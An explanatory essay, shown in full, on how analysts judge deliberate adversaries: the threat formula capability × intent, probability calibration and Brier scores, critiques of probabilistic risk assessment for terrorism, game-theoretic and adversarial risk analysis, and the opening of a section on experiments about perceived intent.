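# Judging deliberate adversaries: why people misjudge threats and how security practitioners reason about intelligent opponents

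## What accurate threat judgement means

Threat judgement means estimating whether someone intends to do harm and whether they can. Intelligence services, police forces and computer-security teams do it professionally. People sometimes dismiss attacks that an enemy is already preparing, and sometimes arm themselves against enemies who are weaker or less hostile than they look. An ordinary building can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its old wiring may short-circuit and start a fire, and a burglar may break in.

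The short circuit is a random failure, meaning a fault or accident whose occurrence does not depend on what the defender knows or does to guard against it. The owner can put in better wiring, but installing a smoke alarm in one room won't cause the wiring to fail in another. The burglar is an adversary, meaning an agent who chooses actions to defeat a defender's aims and can respond to the defences. If the owner puts bars on the front windows, the burglar can go round the back. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) classes such dangers as "adaptive risk", because people can change their behaviour in reaction to protective measures.

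A threat is an adversary's capability and intent to cause a particular harm. A locksmith next door who could open the building in a minute but has no wish to is not a threat, and neither is a resentful former tenant who wants to break in but doesn't know how. Defence analysts write this as "threat = capability × intent", a formula that Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's version defined "threat-perception" as "estimated" capability times "estimated" intent. Later users dropped "perception" and "estimated", but the words matter because nobody observes an opponent's intent directly, and the product can be no better than the two estimates that go into it.

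A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could use to cause harm, such as a rotten latch on a back window. The weakness exists whether or not burglars are nearby. When DHS analysts need numbers for a deliberate attack, they usually treat threat as the likelihood that someone tries and vulnerability as the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Many people confuse the two. TaoSecurity's *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), a post on a security practitioner's blog, criticizes trade journalists who mostly wrote "threat" when they meant a software vulnerability. Official usage is loose too. The *threat source* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The DHS lexicon defines "threat" broadly enough to include a flood, but limits "adversary" to something with both intent and capability.

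### Scoring a probability

The owner can honestly give only a probability that a burglar will come this year, and she has no long run of identical years from which to calculate it. Her answer is a degree of belief, which decision theorists call a subjective probability. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a way to measure it. She chooses between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if the burglar comes, and the second if a blind draw from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles comes up red. If she prefers the urn, she thinks a burglary is at most 30 percent likely. The mix of marbles is adjusted until she has no preference between the bets, and the share of red marbles is then her probability.

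Probability judgements about threats can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Judgements are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, 70 percent of the claims given a 70 percent probability should be true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain every morning in a region where it rains one day in ten. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella because they are the same on rainy and dry days.

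*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article by a US Weather Bureau statistician, gives an example of the opposite case. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed 7 percent of those that put its chance below 20 percent, and half of those that put it at 80 percent or more. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts did separate wet days from dry ones. But the highest probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

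Overconfidence means assigning probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the record justifies; underconfidence is the reverse. An official who gives a 95 percent chance to attacks that happen 60 percent of the time is overconfident, and so is one who gives a 2 percent chance to attacks that happen 15 percent of the time. The first official tends towards false positives (believing in a threat that does not exist) and the second towards false negatives (missing a real threat). Good calibration does not eliminate either error. Of a hundred dangers that a perfectly calibrated analyst puts at 90 percent, about ten will not materialise.

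Brier's article also supplied the usual way of keeping score:

Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. Lower is better. A judgement of 90 percent scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 regardless of what happens. (Brier himself added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here.)

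Confident errors are penalized heavily. Suppose that the statements an official rates at 90 percent are true 60 percent of the time. Her average score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50 percent every time. If she had said 60 percent each time, she would have scored 0.24. She also cannot expect to improve her score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when she says what she believes, and the second is the unpredictability of the event, which she cannot change.

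That second term makes scores hard to compare across subjects. The best possible forecaster of coin flips averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace gives a probability of one in thirteen every time and averages about 0.071. Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077 for the card example, which is the average for a forecaster who calls the ace impossible, but they are right that the better score reflects an easier subject rather than greater skill. *How to measure metacognition* gives a standard breakdown of an average score as the variability of the outcomes, plus an error term for calibration, minus a term called resolution, which is close to discrimination.

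Most threats are rare, and with rare events a complacent judge and a discerning one can both get excellent average scores. If an attack occurs in one week out of a hundred, an analyst who says 0 percent every week scores 0.01, which looks superb. A second analyst, who says 50 percent in two weeks, including the week of the attack, and 0 percent in the rest, scores 0.005. Only the second gave a usable warning, but their scores differ by just 0.005. The fair comparison is with the score someone would get by always quoting the base rate, the ordinary frequency of the event. Brier made that comparison in his own example. Over ten days with rain on three of them, a forecaster who said 30 percent every day would score 0.42 on his scale, which doubles the scores used here. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

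### Estimate and precaution

The Brier score penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally when they are made with equal confidence, although their consequences are rarely equally serious. Analysts should account for that difference when deciding how to respond, after they have estimated the probability of an attack, and should not adjust the estimate for it.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2 percent chance this year of a ruinous burglary that would cost her £1 million. Shutters cost £10,000 and would cut the loss to £200,000. Moving everything to a vault costs £100,000 and would prevent the loss. The table shows the cost of each choice in thousands of pounds, with and without a burglary, followed by the average cost for an owner who puts the chance at 2 percent and for one who puts it at 90 percent.

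| Choice | Burglary | No burglary | Average at 2 percent | Average at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 900 |
| Fit shutters | 210 | 10 | 14 | 190 |
| Use the vault | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the owner puts the chance of a burglary at 2 percent, the shutters are the best buy, even though she thinks she will almost certainly never need them. An owner who believed the burglar was coming would pay for the vault, so people can prepare for the worst case without expecting it. The shutters are the cheapest choice at any probability between 1.25 and 45 percent, so a neighbour who sees them go up learns very little about how likely she thinks a burglary is.

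DHS calls the calculation behind the lower figure break-even analysis. The analyst finds the minimum probability of attack at which a measure pays for itself, then judges whether the real probability is higher. This is often easier than estimating the probability itself, and people who disagree about the estimate can still agree on whether it exceeds the minimum.

The table is simplified in two ways. First, it selects the option with the lowest average cost. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the aim of risk analysis the same way, but an owner who would be bankrupted by the loss might sensibly pay more than the average suggests. Second, it keeps the 2 percent figure fixed, although a burglar who notices the shutters may change his plans.

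The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. The National Academies committee heard from Martin Hellman, who has put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, to the nearest factor of ten. He starts with bounds he considers absurd, 1 percent a day and one in a million a year, and moves them inward until he can no longer rule them out. The method is intuitive, and the committee notes that it has not been widely tested. On Hellman's figure, war is very unlikely in any given year, but the chance of war over fifty years would be about 40 percent if the yearly figure stayed constant. Someone who accepts these numbers can favour expensive precautions without thinking nuclear war is likely.

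In practice, people often let the policy they prefer determine how likely they say a threat is. An official who wants security shutters says that a burglary is probable, while a critic who thinks the shutters are too expensive says that it will never happen.

The search for Osama bin Laden is a cleaner example, at least in how it ended. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that in spring 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30 to 95 percent. Obama settled on about fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, because an even chance was enough given what was at stake. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also have wanted the advisers to say how far their estimates might move if new information came in. There is more reason to consider waiting if another month of surveillance could move the estimate from 50 percent to 90 or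 10 than if nothing is likely to change it.

### What one outcome can show

Bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, so the CIA team leader who put the probability at 95 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0025, and the doubters who put it at 30 percent get 0.49 (lower is better). If the compound had belonged to a drug dealer, which the evidence also allowed, the scores would have been 0.90 and 0.09. We can't tell from this case alone whether the team leader read the evidence better than anyone else in the room or was someone who says 95 percent about most things.

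Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. His judgement may have been poor, or he may have been unlucky, since a general whose 70 percent estimates are correct will still lose three times in ten. A single event can refute only an estimate of 0 or 100 percent, though it is some evidence about others. If the owner of a house put the chance of a burglary at 2 percent and a neighbour put it at 50, a burglary should shift belief towards the neighbour's estimate. But calibration compares stated probabilities with how often events happen across a whole set of judgements, so it can't be assessed from one.

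Testing calibration takes many judgements. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten claims a 90 percent chance each, seven or fewer will prove true about one time in fourteen. With a hundred such claims, seventy or fewer proving true would be almost impossible. Testing low probabilities takes far more cases. Suppose a security service watches fifty groups and correctly gives each a 2 percent chance of attacking this year. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 64 percent. The service will probably be surprised by a group it had called very unlikely to attack, even though all its estimates were correct. False alarms can also follow from correct estimates. If an agency warns whenever it sees a 30 percent chance of attack, no attack will follow about seven in ten of its warnings, but those warnings may be exactly what its government needs.

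The cases that draw attention make this worse because they are not a random sample. Legislators are far more likely to hold hearings after an attack than after a quiet year. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the Arab uprisings of 2011, which few people foresaw. Even the region's own leaders missed them, yet Congress promptly held hearings about an intelligence failure. An analyst with an excellent record who gets "a 'big one' wrong" is also judged by an unrepresentative case, since the US intelligence agencies kept no systematic record of accuracy that she could cite in her defence.

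Being right about one threat is also poor evidence of good judgement on its own, since someone who suspects everybody will be right about Hitler. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) compares how Churchill and Chamberlain read Hitler. Jervis argues that both men fitted each new event to what they already believed, although Churchill was right, and that the evidence available at the time can support the wrong view as well as the correct one, or better. He makes a similar point about professional diplomats, whose training alerts them to aggressors. They rarely miss one, but they more often see aggression where there is none, as he thinks British Foreign Office officials did with Germany before 1914.

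Many intelligence analysts conclude from all this that they should not be graded on accuracy. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, quotes their objection: "Excellent analyses can still produce inaccurate forecasts." They would prefer reviewers to judge whether the reasoning was sound. They also object that every intelligence question is unique, so a tally would be meaningless. Friedman and Zeckhauser have the stronger argument. Luck can make one estimate a poor test of an analyst, but it averages out over hundreds. The questions can each be unique because the tally measures the analyst's accuracy, not the odds of any one event. Sound procedure is worth having, but the only way to check whether it leads to accurate estimates is to count the outcomes.

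Counts of this sort, especially scored forecasts, are the only evidence that measures calibration and discrimination directly. They need many judgements with clear answers, which tends to restrict them to questions that resolve soon, or to questionnaires like Friedman's survey of nearly 2,000 security officials. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter knows the truth and changes one thing at a time, but the stakes are usually small and the opponents are usually strangers. Official inquiries examine cases with real stakes, and can establish who knew what and where a warning stopped. Because they start from a known disaster, they cannot show how often the same habits of mind led to the right answer. Formal models show what follows if an opponent has certain aims and information, but not whether he has them. Studies of security practice can measure how many of a system's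 known weaknesses a team of analysts finds, which tests the team's ability to search more than its ability to judge probabilities.

Judgements about the gravest threats are the hardest to check by any of these means. Modellers can test a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but the National Academies committee found almost no data for calibrating estimates of nuclear risk.

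## How risk calculations change when an opponent chooses

When analysts have no record of past events to count, they usually estimate the probability of an outcome by combining the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. Engineers developed this technique, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors, which had little operating history at first. They list the chains of events that could end in disaster (a pipe bursts, then the backup pump fails to start) and assign a probability to each event. After the attacks of September 2001, US government laboratories proposed using the same technique for terrorism, and DHS adopted it.

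Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the usual formula for a deliberate attack:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of a successful attack

If a port has a 10 percent chance of being attacked this year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the risk is 50 expected deaths a year. DHS analysts use the first two factors as numerical measures of threat and vulnerability.

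Ezell and colleagues were defending the formula against a National Research Council committee that had reviewed DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The committee told DHS to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. Its approach derives the probability of an attack from a model of the terrorist's decision. Ezell and colleagues wanted experts to estimate that probability from intelligence and enter it into the formula.

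One argument for putting numbers on the likelihood of an attack is that intelligence analysts already estimate it for governments, but in words, which readers can interpret differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65/35 in favour. The State Department had understood the odds to be much lower, and when Kent asked the others who had written the estimate, their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

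The other argument is that every probability depends on what the assessor knows. An engineer's estimate depends on what she knows about the pump, and a terrorism analyst's depends on what he knows about a group's motives, its capabilities and the defences now in place. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between the two. If the defences change, the analyst revises the estimate. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, had already built a version of the method in which the likelihood of attack changes as defenders spend money.

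It seems right that an analyst can assign a probability to what an opponent will do, since nothing in the mathematics rules out a degree of belief about a person. But the opponent acts on his own beliefs and information, including whatever he has worked out about the analyst's.

### Estimates that change the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with some deliberately simple cases. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult, so he picks the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank as most likely have no chance of happening.

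In another case, the attacker does not know which attack would work, so he trusts the defender's experts and carries out whichever one they rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking then predicts his attack correctly only because he follows it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. A forecast has no such effect on a tornado.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a recent West Point review of more than sixty works on terrorism risk, dismisses this kind of objection as tautological. The objection assumes that attackers know how analysts assign their probabilities, and it seems to imply that nobody should calculate any. That is a reasonable answer to the two rankings, up to a point. An attacker can infer what the defender is worried about from where the guards are standing, without stealing the document, but he will often infer it badly, and many attackers won't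 try.

In a third case, which requires no leak, the attacker chooses when to strike. The formula's middle factor, vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs", so it depends on that timing. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. An attacker who strikes on the first day it reaches 50 percent will act on the second day, on average, and succeed 75 percent of the time. One who waits for 90 percent will act on the tenth day, on average, and succeed 95 percent of the time. An inspector who tested the same target on random days would estimate its vulnerability at 50 percent, which is too low for both attackers.

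### Two targets

Brown and Cox's main example also holds when the estimates are secret, so the charge of tautology doesn't apply to it. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B, which might be attacks on two port cities. At the start, both sides believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks whichever plan gives him the better chance.

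A successful attack on an undefended city kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both cities lightly, cutting deaths in either to 200,000. Her measures reduce the deaths from a successful attack but don't change the chance of success, so this attacker has no reason to react to them.

If the attacker can learn nothing more before acting, he chooses B. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 million lives if the defender has protected B heavily, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 million if she has protected both cities lightly. She should put all her resources into B, as the standard calculation recommends.

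Now suppose the attacker can research plan B and learn for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, so he carries it out and succeeds. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail, so he turns to plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. His overall chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and with no defences the expected loss would be 720,000 lives.

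Protecting B heavily reduces the loss to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.18 million, which saves 540,000 lives. Protecting both cities lightly reduces it to 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 million, which saves 576,000. Protecting B heavily was the better defence before and is now the worse one, although the defender's information about the two cities has not changed.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A if both would work. He attacks A with probability 0.3, attacks B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise does not attack. The table shows the expected loss of life in each case, calculated from their figures.

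| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that he attacks A is therefore 0, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on what he can find out. (Brown and Cox's list gives these figures correctly, but their summary sentence has 1 instead of 0.) The defender may not know which figure applies, even if her experts are perfectly calibrated about whether each plan would work.

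Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice of target. Suppose it could only change his estimate for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and his estimate for A to 0.35 or 0.25. The lowest estimate for B is still higher than the highest for A, so he attacks B whatever he learns, and the standard calculation leads to the right advice.

Brown and Cox wrongly conclude from the example that the risk to the defender is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that he then sees that some attacks aren't worth trying. The chance that he attempts an attack does fall, from 1 to 0.72, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 0.72. That is the same as when he can research only B, and higher than the 0.60 with no research. Failed attacks do the defender no harm in this example, so she is worse off when he can research both plans than when he can research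 neither.

The formula that Ezell and colleagues defend is still correct as arithmetic, provided the analyst enters the right numbers. When the attacker can research B, an attack on B succeeds every time it occurs, even though 0.6 is still the defender's honest estimate of whether plan B would work. Entering 0.6 as the chance of success "given that it occurs" ignores the fact that the attacker chooses when to attack. Brown and Cox object that analysts usually write down a single number based on their own information, without modeling what the attacker might learn. They don't claim that such modeling is impossible, so an analyst could agree with them and still fully accept Ezell and colleagues' theory of probability.

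### Records of past attacks

Attack statistics can mislead a defender even though they reflect what attackers really chose. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented set of records in which 46 percent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 percent of 1,011 type B attacks. If the defender can strengthen her defences against only one type, A seems the obvious choice.

The attackers know something she doesn't, which is that some of their teams are elite and some are ordinary.

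| Team | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of team. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite teams carried out most type A attacks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the defender blocks type A and all teams switch to type B, with each kind of team keeping its existing type B success rate, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29 to 49 percent.

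The numbers are a bit contrived. The elite teams' 91 percent comes from only eleven attacks, and they must have had some reason to choose the harder type a thousand times. Perhaps type A does more damage, so pushing them towards type B might still be worthwhile. But a defender can't tell that from the pooled figures. The success rates in her records are those of attackers who chose each target under the old defences, and her new defences may lead different attackers to choose it.

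### Rare weaknesses and layered safeguards

An opponent's ability to search for weaknesses also changes what it means for one to be rare. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a calculation to introduce the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways someone could make a system fail. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the piece, which is written as a dialogue.

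Suppose a program accepts messages of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, which Yudkowsky rounds to 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one message in every 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. If the program had received a billion random messages a second since the Big Bang, it would have handled fewer than 10²⁷ of them, and the chance that even one was bad would be less than one in 10²²⁷³. An engineer worried only about random failure could ignore the flaw.

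Someone who understands the program chooses his messages instead of sending random ones. He can read the code, find the line that goes wrong and work backwards to a message that reaches it, or he can learn from partial success. A lock with a ten-digit code has 10 billion combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 100 tries.

The number of bad inputs doesn't show how hard they are to find. Rarity protects against an opponent only when he can do no better than guess. A well-made encryption key, for example, is one of a vast number of possible keys, and it protects a message because a wrong guess gives the attacker no hint about the right one.

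Layered safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. Multiplying 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other *given the first* (Paté-Cornell, 2025, *Quantitative Risk Analysis*). If a power cut disables all three safeguards once in 1,000 times, the whole system fails at least that often, which is at least a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

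Engineers look for shared causes of failure, and an adversary can be one. Suppose one intruder in a hundred has stolen a pass that opens all three doors, and the other ninety-nine can't open any of them. Each door, tested on its own, would stop 99 percent of intruders. The three doors together would also stop 99 percent. Any intruder who opens the first door has the pass, so the chance that he opens the second is 100 percent.

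Yudkowsky makes the same point about a programmer who encrypts a password file, hides the key elsewhere on the disk, encrypts that key too, and continues until there are seven keys. An attacker who has obtained the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add very little protection. The extra code may also contain a bug that lets the attacker in.

### What the alternatives require

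Several methods include the attacker's decision in the risk calculation. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that judging what an attacker is likely to do is complex, especially because he adapts to the defences, and that modelling his decision helps by breaking the judgement into parts. Parnell had earlier warned, in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change how risks rank and may make them look smaller than they are.

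#### Game theory

In the game-theory model closest to most security problems, the defender moves first. The attacker sees her defence and responds as best he can, so she works out his best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that leaves her best off. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that security agencies use models of this kind to schedule vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on international flights and Coast Guard patrols.

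*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) includes a small example with two sites. The chance that an attack on a site succeeds is one minus the share of her resources that the defender places there. If the attacker can see the allocation, the defender should divide her resources equally. An attack on either site then succeeds half the time, and any other division would leave a weaker site for him to choose.

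To solve such a game, the defender has to know what the attacker wants and how likely he thinks each attack is to work. The textbook version also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists can relax this assumption by allowing several types of attacker, but they usually still assume that both sides assign the same probabilities to those types. Terrorists and intruders try to hide their aims and beliefs, and they may not know their own odds of success. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that a computer intruder in an unfamiliar network has no reliable probabilities to reason with.

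Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, also criticize game theory on practical grounds. It tends to lead to expensive protection because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing he can, and real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. Some games also have several equilibria (combinations of choices from which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice), with no clear way to tell which one the other side has in mind.

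#### Adversarial risk analysis

Banks and colleagues favour a method that drops the assumption of common knowledge. The analyst takes one side, say the defender's, and uses only what the defender believes. She picks the defence with the lowest value of

Expected loss = sum, over all possible attacks, of (probability that he chooses the attack × expected loss if he does)

This calculation looks like the old formula, but the probability of each attack comes from simulating the attacker's choices. The analyst uses probability distributions to describe her uncertainty about the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. A computer then draws thousands of possible attackers from these distributions and works out what each would do. If 30 percent of the simulated attackers choose plan A, she gives plan A a probability of 30 percent.

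Suppose the defender of the two ports thinks there is a probability r that the attacker can research plan B, and otherwise expects him to learn nothing. Her expected loss in millions of lives is 0.06 + 0.12r if she protects B heavily and 0.12 + 0.024r if she protects both ports lightly. These are equal when r is 0.625, so she should spread her defences only if she thinks it more than 62.5 percent likely that he can do the research. Brown and Cox's reversal can therefore happen, but only with a fairly well-informed attacker.

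Rios and Rios Insua show how much the result can depend on the defender's beliefs. In a second version of their two-site problem, the defender originally divided her resources equally, but the attacker can't see this division. She believes he overestimates what she has at Site 1. Her best choice, according to the calculation, is then to move 15 percent of her total resources from Site 1 to Site 2 in his full view. She expects this to reinforce his mistake, and puts the chance that he attacks the stronger Site 2 at 94 percent.

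On those figures, his attack succeeds about 37 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the equal division. But if she is wrong about him and he knows the true allocation, he attacks Site 1 and succeeds 65 percent of the time.

The defender may also need to estimate what the attacker thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he will do. Rios and Rios Insua continue this chain for as long as the defender has information to support it. They then end it with a probability distribution that expresses ignorance, and check whether the recommendation depends much on that distribution. If it does, she needs more information before she can rely on the answer. The chain may not need to be very long, since studies cited by Banks and colleagues suggest that people rarely reason more than two steps deep outside highly structured games such as chess.

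Even so, the method requires the defender to make many judgements. In one of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States, and terrorists decide whether to try to hijack one. Although each side has only two options, the defender has to fill in eight tables of utilities and probabilities, divide the attackers into two classes, and estimate what each class believes about her. Rios and Rios Insua acknowledge that real problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, would become intractable without further simplification.

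The evidence that adversarial risk analysis leads to better decisions comes mostly from simulations. Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, applied it to whether police should use software to pick out suspicious visitors to extremist websites. Their model generally led to more cautious decisions about deploying the software than a standard game-theoretic model did, and it took more computing. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) reports a designed experiment on routing a convoy past an opponent who can make its journey harder, and finds that a traveller who uses adversarial risk analysis has an advantage. These results show that modelling an opponent helps when he resembles the opponents in the model, but they can't show how often a real security service would describe its enemies well enough to benefit.

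#### Robust optimisation

Brown and Cox themselves prefer not to assign a single probability to each attack. Instead, the defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what she knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the table for the two ports, the worst expected loss is 612,000 lives if she protects A, 342,000 if she protects B and 144,000 if she protects both, so she protects both.

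This spares her from estimating how likely each possibility is, but it increases her expected losses when the worst case is improbable. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker can research B and a 90 percent chance that he will learn nothing. Protecting B heavily would result in an expected loss of 72,000 lives, but under robust optimisation she would still protect both, with an expected loss of about 122,000. The method also protects her only against possibilities she has listed. If the attacker has a plan C that never occurred to her, her table leaves out the real worst case.

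For infrastructure, Brown and Cox would have analysts focus on working out which losses the system could survive, rather than on guessing where terrorists will strike. With a power grid, they would ask whether losing a given substation could cause a wide blackout, and where spare capacity would prevent it. To answer these questions, an analyst needs to know what the attacker is capable of and how the grid behaves as a whole, but not what the attacker wants.

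#### Deterrence and deception

A defender can also try to change the attacker's decision, whereas a random failure involves no decision to change. Announcing an inspection programme, for example, does not make a pipe less likely to burst. Ezell and colleagues cite an assessment that countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from firing them at airliners.

Ignorance can also deter an attacker. Suppose the attacker in the two-port example won't act without at least a 70 percent chance of success. If he can't research either plan, he doesn't attack, because his best option has only a 60 percent chance. If he can research B, the chance that he attacks and succeeds rises from zero to 60 percent. Against this attacker, keeping information about plan B secret might help the defender more than adding another layer of protection.

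To deter an adversary, a defender has to know what he values, get a message to him and have him believe it. The defender also has to consider where he will go instead. Ezell and colleagues think it is "next to impossible" to determine whether a terrorist has noticed a particular defence and changed his plans because of it, so they suggest showing decision-makers the original estimate of risk alongside the revised one.

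Their doubt applies even more strongly to deception. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) proposes that defenders of computer networks leak selected information to mislead intruders about where the defences are, then plan around the resulting beliefs. In the model, the defender knows the distribution of those beliefs because she designed the deception. A real defender would know what she had leaked but would have to guess who had seen it and how they had interpreted it.

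### Where ordinary probabilities still work

None of this affects the hazards for which engineers invented probabilistic risk assessment, such as earthquakes and worn bearings, because they don't respond to anyone's estimates. Conventional methods also work for much of an attack calculation. For a given attack and defence, they can estimate whether the attack would succeed and what damage it would do. Banks and colleagues consider these methods mature, and say that the hardest number to obtain is the probability that the attacker chooses that attack.

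It may still be possible to estimate that number when one option is so much better for the attacker that nothing he is likely to learn would change his mind. Patterns across many attackers can also be fairly steady even when no single attacker is predictable. The Combating Terrorism Center's review describes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience, though their individual attacks don't become deadlier. An insurer could use that pattern, but it would be of little help to someone deciding which of two ports to protect.

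Paté-Cornell doesn't think terrorism needs a separate kind of risk analysis. She applies the same quantitative method to insurgents and computer intruders, using one diagram to show both sides' decisions and how each side's knowledge and actions affect the other's next move. One such analysis covered an insurgency on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Her position is compatible with most of Brown and Cox's criticism, because the attacker's choices in her models depend on what the attacker knows.

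Official practice is often much cruder. The US Department of Defense's Joint Risk Analysis Methodology defines risk as a function of probability and consequence. One part of the department compares the threat a group poses with the pressure that counterterrorism operations are putting on it, and converts the result into a probability score from 1 to 4. It multiplies this by a consequence score from 1 to 4, on which the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* rates 1 and the attacks of September 2001 rate 3. An attack that threatens the nation's existence but scores 1 for probability therefore gets the same risk score, 4, as a minor attack that scores 4 for probability. The probability score reflects what the defenders are doing, but neither risk score reflects how the group would respond if the department moved its forces to deal with the other attack.

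## Experiments on how people judge intent and anticipate opponents

Every method of estimating the risk of an attack relies at some point on a person's judgement of what an opponent wants and will do next. A real opponent's aims are hidden, so psychologists and political scientists test this judgement with invented opponents. They write a story or program an attacker, change one detail for some participants, and see what difference it makes.

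### The size of a deliberate harm

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people judge a harm to be greater when someone meant to cause it. In their first experiment, 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment had cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who thought the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

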